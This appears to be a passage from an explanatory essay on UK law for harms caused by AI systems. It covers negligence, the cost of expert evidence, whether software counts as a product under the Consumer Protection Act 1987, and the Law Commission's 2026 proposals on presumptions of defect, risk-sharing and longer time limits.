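*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, argues that leaving so much to contract gives large technology companies "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems. Deployers are often less powerful and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

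This is a serious objection to relying on contract, though it affects patients less directly than hospitals. A developer's contract with a hospital does not bind the patient, but it affects whether the hospital can recover what it pays out. It also affects the developer's incentives, because a company that has passed its losses to customers has less reason to prevent them. A&O Shearman sees application developers caught between customers who want protection and a model supplier that refuses to give it. Whittaker accepts that how these negotiations work in practice is separate from what contract law allows.

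The committee proposes an AI Bill that would impose due diligence duties on everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). This would reduce the Commission's uncertainty about who has to do what. Whether a victim could claim damages for a breach would depend on how Parliament wrote the duties.

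The government had two months to reply. In its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, the campaign group Open Rights Group gives the deadline as 14 November and complains that no reply has appeared. Meanwhile, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and thought a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm might be needed.

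### Professionals who use AI, and those who do not

When a patient or client sues a professional, the dispute is usually about what a competent member of the profession would have done. The Taskforce thinks a professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model, failing to check its output or putting confidential information into an insecure system. It thinks a professional may also be negligent for not using AI, a possibility Vos had raised in a speech in March 2024, according to DAC Beachcroft. The Taskforce's example, reported by Mills & Reeve, is a radiologist who does not use a highly effective system for finding tumours that was available at reasonable cost. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers found the example in the draft too simple, because a new tool becomes the required standard only after large studies show its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it. The Law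 Commission raises a harder case, in which a doctor overrules a system that is better than doctors at the task and the patient suffers. It leaves open whether the doctor could be in breach of duty. Under the ordinary test, the doctor would have a good defence if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, but that defence will weaken if the profession comes to trust the system more than its own members.

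### Cost, secrecy and expert evidence

If the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, the family could prove all the facts and still lose in negligence, which is a gap in legal doctrine. Other victims will have a good claim in law but no affordable way to prove it. The Law Commission treats this second problem as one of access to justice, and changing the rules on causation would only partly solve it.

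Explaining an AI system's behaviour will usually need expensive expert evidence. In a hypothetical £30,000 claim where the experts cost £50,000, a solicitor would risk more on the evidence than the client could win. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned that uncertainty about how courts will approach causation makes such cases very risky for law firms, so injured people may struggle to find a lawyer. The final Statement says more about causation than the draft the association was answering, but it remains uncertain whether a court will extend *Fairchild*.

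Cross (2026) reported in March, in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*, that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, also wanted clearer law on AI liability. Clearer law would help a solicitor judge whether a case was worth taking, but it would not reduce the expert's fee.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. The Commission describes *State v Loomis*, an American case in which a court sentenced an offender partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose scoring method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the offender's challenge, although one judge said the developers had given few answers about how the program worked. In an English civil claim, a judge can order a company to disclose confidential documents and restrict who sees them. But most disclosure happens after a claim has started, and the injured person needs evidence earlier to decide whether to sue. The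 association points out that someone hurt by a product may still have the product but is unlikely to have access to its software.

The human rights committee's proposed Bill would help with part of this. According to Rijo, organisations deploying systems with significant effects on people would have to disclose when they use AI and what for. A patient would then know that an AI system had read the scan, but would still need an expert to find out why it missed the tumour.

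## Liability without fault: is software a product?

The family of the infant injured by the domestic robot may have a claim under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 even if the manufacturer was careful. The Act imposes strict liability, which means the manufacturer is liable without proof of fault if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury.

Parliament passed the Act to implement a 1985 European directive. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, the Act aimed to give consumers a simpler route to compensation, since they may know far less than the manufacturer about how a product works.

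### What the family would have to prove

Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought it. They can sue the producer, a business that presented itself as the producer by putting its own brand on the product, or the company that imported it into the UK. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify one of these or its own supplier when asked. None of them can exclude this liability by contract.

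A product is defective if it is not as safe as "persons generally are entitled to expect". The court looks at all the circumstances, including the marketing, the warnings, the likely uses and the time of supply. People can reasonably expect a cleaning robot not to hurt an infant, and if one does, the family may not need to explain why. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a cyclist's handlebar snapped, and the Court of Appeal held that he did not have to prove exactly what was wrong with it.

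But a product can injure someone without being defective. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), part of an artificial hip broke inside a patient, and the High Court found no defect, because no medical product is completely safe. The robot's makers would cite its testing record.

The makers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of supply was too limited for a producer to be expected to discover the defect. The courts have interpreted this defence narrowly. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when nobody could screen the blood for it. The defence failed because the risk was already known. The robot's makers know that AI systems do unexpected things, though they could argue that this is too general to count as knowledge of the defect that injured the infant.

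Finally, a claim under the Act expires ten years after the producer supplied the product. This "long-stop" applies even to children, who normally have until they are 21 to sue for personal injury. An infant injured by a new robot would lose the claim at about the age of 11.

### Where the Act probably stops

The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. The Taskforce concludes that this covers AI built into a tangible product, such as the robot, but is unlikely to cover pure software.

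There is little English case law on whether software is a product. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a dispute about a faulty program for calculating local taxes, one Court of Appeal judge said that a disk carrying a program counted as goods but the program alone did not. His remark concerned sales law and did not decide the case. If the same reasoning applied to the 1987 Act, a dangerous program could be a product when sold on a disk but not when downloaded.

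The Taskforce says that any change is a matter for the Law Commission's review. Judges could develop the common law themselves in the cryptoassets cases, but they have much less room here because they have to apply a definition that Parliament wrote for physical goods.

### What the Law Commission proposes

Dissatisfaction with the Act predates the current debate about AI. Osborne Clarke traces the review partly to a 2021 consultation on the Commission's work programme, in which respondents supported reform. The July 2025 discussion paper confirmed that the pending project would consider AI. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* notes that the Commission already saw potential for liability gaps under the present regime.

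The Law Commission's *Product Liability* terms of reference, published on 8 December 2025, are blunter, calling the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of technologies such as AI. Freshfields took this to mean that the Commission had moved from asking whether to reform the Act to asking how.

The product liability consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The main proposals for AI are:

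- **Products:** software and AI systems would count, whether they come inside a device, on a disk or by download. So would design features of social media and other online platforms.
- **Defendants:** online marketplaces, fulfilment service providers (such as warehouses that store and dispatch goods for sellers) and UK authorised representatives of manufacturers could be liable.
- **Proof:** courts would have a clearer framework for deciding what is defective, with a presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism to help with hard cases.
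- **Damage:** claimants could recover for destroyed or corrupted data and for property with mixed private and professional uses. Psychiatric harm would have a new framework.
- **Time limits:** the ten-year period would restart when a producer substantially modified a product, and would become 25 years for latent harm, which takes a long time to appear.

These proposals are provisional, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

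The wider definition of a product could expose foundation model developers to strict liability, because the Act already makes the producer of a defective component liable. If an AI system is a product, a model inside an app could be a component, and the model's developer could be liable even to people to whom it owes no duty in negligence. The developer might still avoid liability by showing that the defect was entirely due to the app's design.

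The proposed time limits account for software updates after sale. Suppose a manufacturer supplies a robot in 2028, substantially changes its software in 2036, and the new software injures someone in 2040. At present, the long-stop would normally bar claims from 2038 onwards. Under the proposal, the 2036 change would start a new ten-year period. Parties will argue about which updates are substantial, because a company may release dozens of small ones that together change how a robot behaves.

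### Proving that an AI system is defective

Even if the law treats software as a product, a court must still decide whether a particular piece of software is defective. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the usual test is hard to apply to AI products because they exhibit "behavior", whereas a traditional product has a fixed condition (abstract in *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The law has standards for how people and companies should behave, but not for how products should.

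A patient may be able to prove that a diagnostic system missed a tumour, but every such system misses some, as radiologists do. To show that this one was less safe than people are entitled to expect, the patient might need to know how often it fails on similar scans, and the developer holds most of that evidence. The terms of reference acknowledge that the opacity, autonomy and adaptiveness of AI may make a defect harder to prove.

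The Commission's first answer is a rebuttable presumption. In general, a presumption of this kind works as follows:

1. The claimant proves certain basic facts, which are easier to establish than the defect itself.
2. The court then treats the product as defective.
3. The producer can try to prove that it was not, for example with test results.
4. If the evidence is evenly balanced at the end, the claimant wins on this point. Without the presumption, the claimant would lose.

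The patient would still have to show that the defect caused harm. If the tumour was already untreatable when the system missed it, a presumption of defect would not help.

The presumption's effect depends heavily on what a patient must show to trigger it. If one missed tumour were enough, developers would have to defend themselves whenever their systems made a mistake, however good the systems were. But if the patient needed a costly expert report, the presumption would do little for people who cannot afford to sue.

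The second answer is a risk-sharing mechanism for cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. The Commission's list of key proposals does not specify how the parties would divide the loss. One existing model is *Barker v Corus*, which divided liability by share of risk. If a court took a similar approach to the patient's claim and found a 40% chance that a defect had caused £300,000 of harm, it would award £120,000, whereas the patient would get nothing under the ordinary rules.

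Risk-sharing could also reduce some claimants' damages. A patient with a 60% chance now receives the full £300,000, but would receive only £180,000 if courts shared the risk in that case too. Limiting risk-sharing to exceptional cases would protect most patients from this reduction, unless courts came to treat every AI case as exceptional.

### The same error in a robot and an app

Suppose an AI model wrongly classes mixing bleach with an acidic descaler as safe, when the mixture produces chlorine gas. A household robot running the model mixes them while cleaning a bathroom, and the gas injures the owner's flatmate. In another flat, a downloaded app running the same model gives its user instructions to mix them. The user does so, and the gas injures that user's flatmate.

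Under present law, the first flatmate has a strong claim against the robot's manufacturer, however carefully the manufacturer tested the robot. The robot is a product, and people are entitled to expect that it will not fill a bathroom with poisonous gas. The defence for undiscoverable defects would fail, because chemists have long known about this reaction.

The second flatmate probably cannot use the Act, because the app is pure software. They would have to sue in negligence and prove that the app company owed them a duty and failed to take reasonable care. If the company tested the app properly and the model still made this one mistake, the claim fails. A user who had paid for the app might have a claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, but the flatmate has no contract with the company.

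Under the proposals, both flatmates could claim without proving fault. The second would have a somewhat harder case, because a person's actions came between the app and the gas. The company could argue that it had told users to check safety advice and that the bleach carried a warning not to mix it with acids. A court would consider these warnings when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect. It might also find the user partly to blame, but that alone would not reduce the flatmate's damages.

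This seems to me a much better place to draw the line.

The two flatmates suffered the same injury from the same error, and compensating only one of them because the model came inside a machine is hard to justify. Whether the system acted by itself or advised someone who could have checked the advice is at least relevant to how safe it needed to be.

### Objections from both sides

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against making software vendors liable for insecure products and argued that such liability would stifle innovation (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Freshfields is similarly concerned that reform strongly favouring claimants would burden businesses and deter investment.

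The Commission replies that businesses need to know their potential liability, and that insurers need clear law to price the risks of new technology. This is a good reason to settle whether software is a product, but a clear rule excluding software would meet those needs equally well. The case for including it has to rest on fairness to people like the second flatmate, and on a developer's ability to spread the cost of rare injuries across all its customers.

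Companies that sell in the EU will face much of this liability anyway. The EU's 2024 directive extends strict liability to software and AI, for products placed on the market after December 2026, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. It also includes presumptions to help claimants and a 25-year long-stop in some cases. CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland is due to adopt the directive by 9 December 2026.

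Claimants' representatives worry more about the cost of suing. In response to an earlier consultation, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) asked for "opt-out" group actions, in which one claim covers everyone affected unless they choose to leave. The think tank IPPR likewise argues in *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* that UK civil procedure thwarts people who try to take technology companies to court.

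A faulty app could cause minor injuries to thousands of people, and perhaps none of them would have a claim large enough to pay for experts. In a separate project, announced on 20 April 2026, the Law Commission is considering whether to introduce class actions for consumers (Crown Office Chambers, *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation*, 2026). Until that project produces a new procedure, a reformed 1987 Act could give many people a right they cannot afford to enforce.

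### Losses the Act would still not cover

Even if the Act defined "product" much more widely, it would not cover some of the most likely harms from AI. It covers only death, personal injury and more than £275 of damage to private property, and excludes damage to the defective product itself. The table shows when a claimant could recover without proving fault.

| Harm from a defective AI system | Robot, present law | Downloaded app, present law | Either, under the proposals |
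|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| Damage to a £1,000 carpet at home | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used equally for work and home | No | No | Yes |
| Deleted family photographs | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Savings lost through bad financial advice | No | No | Not among the key proposals |

Psychiatric harm is harder to classify. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition, but it does not specify how to treat cases such as a companion chatbot worsening a user's depression. This gap matters more once software and the design of social media platforms count as products.

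Even if software counted as a product, liability without fault would not cover pure financial loss. Investors misled by a company's AI system would still have to rely on contract, misrepresentation or negligence, as would a firm that lost money because of a system's bad price forecast.

The same limit affects businesses hit by cyberattacks. Martin cites an estimate that the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Most losses of that kind are financial, and the Act does not cover property used only for business, so treating software as a product would not by itself make its suppliers pay for those losses.

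In the budget of 28 October 2026, the government said it would consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", building on the Commission's review. The commitment is a single bullet point, and ministers have not said whether they want to let victims sue, impose security duties on software companies, or do both.
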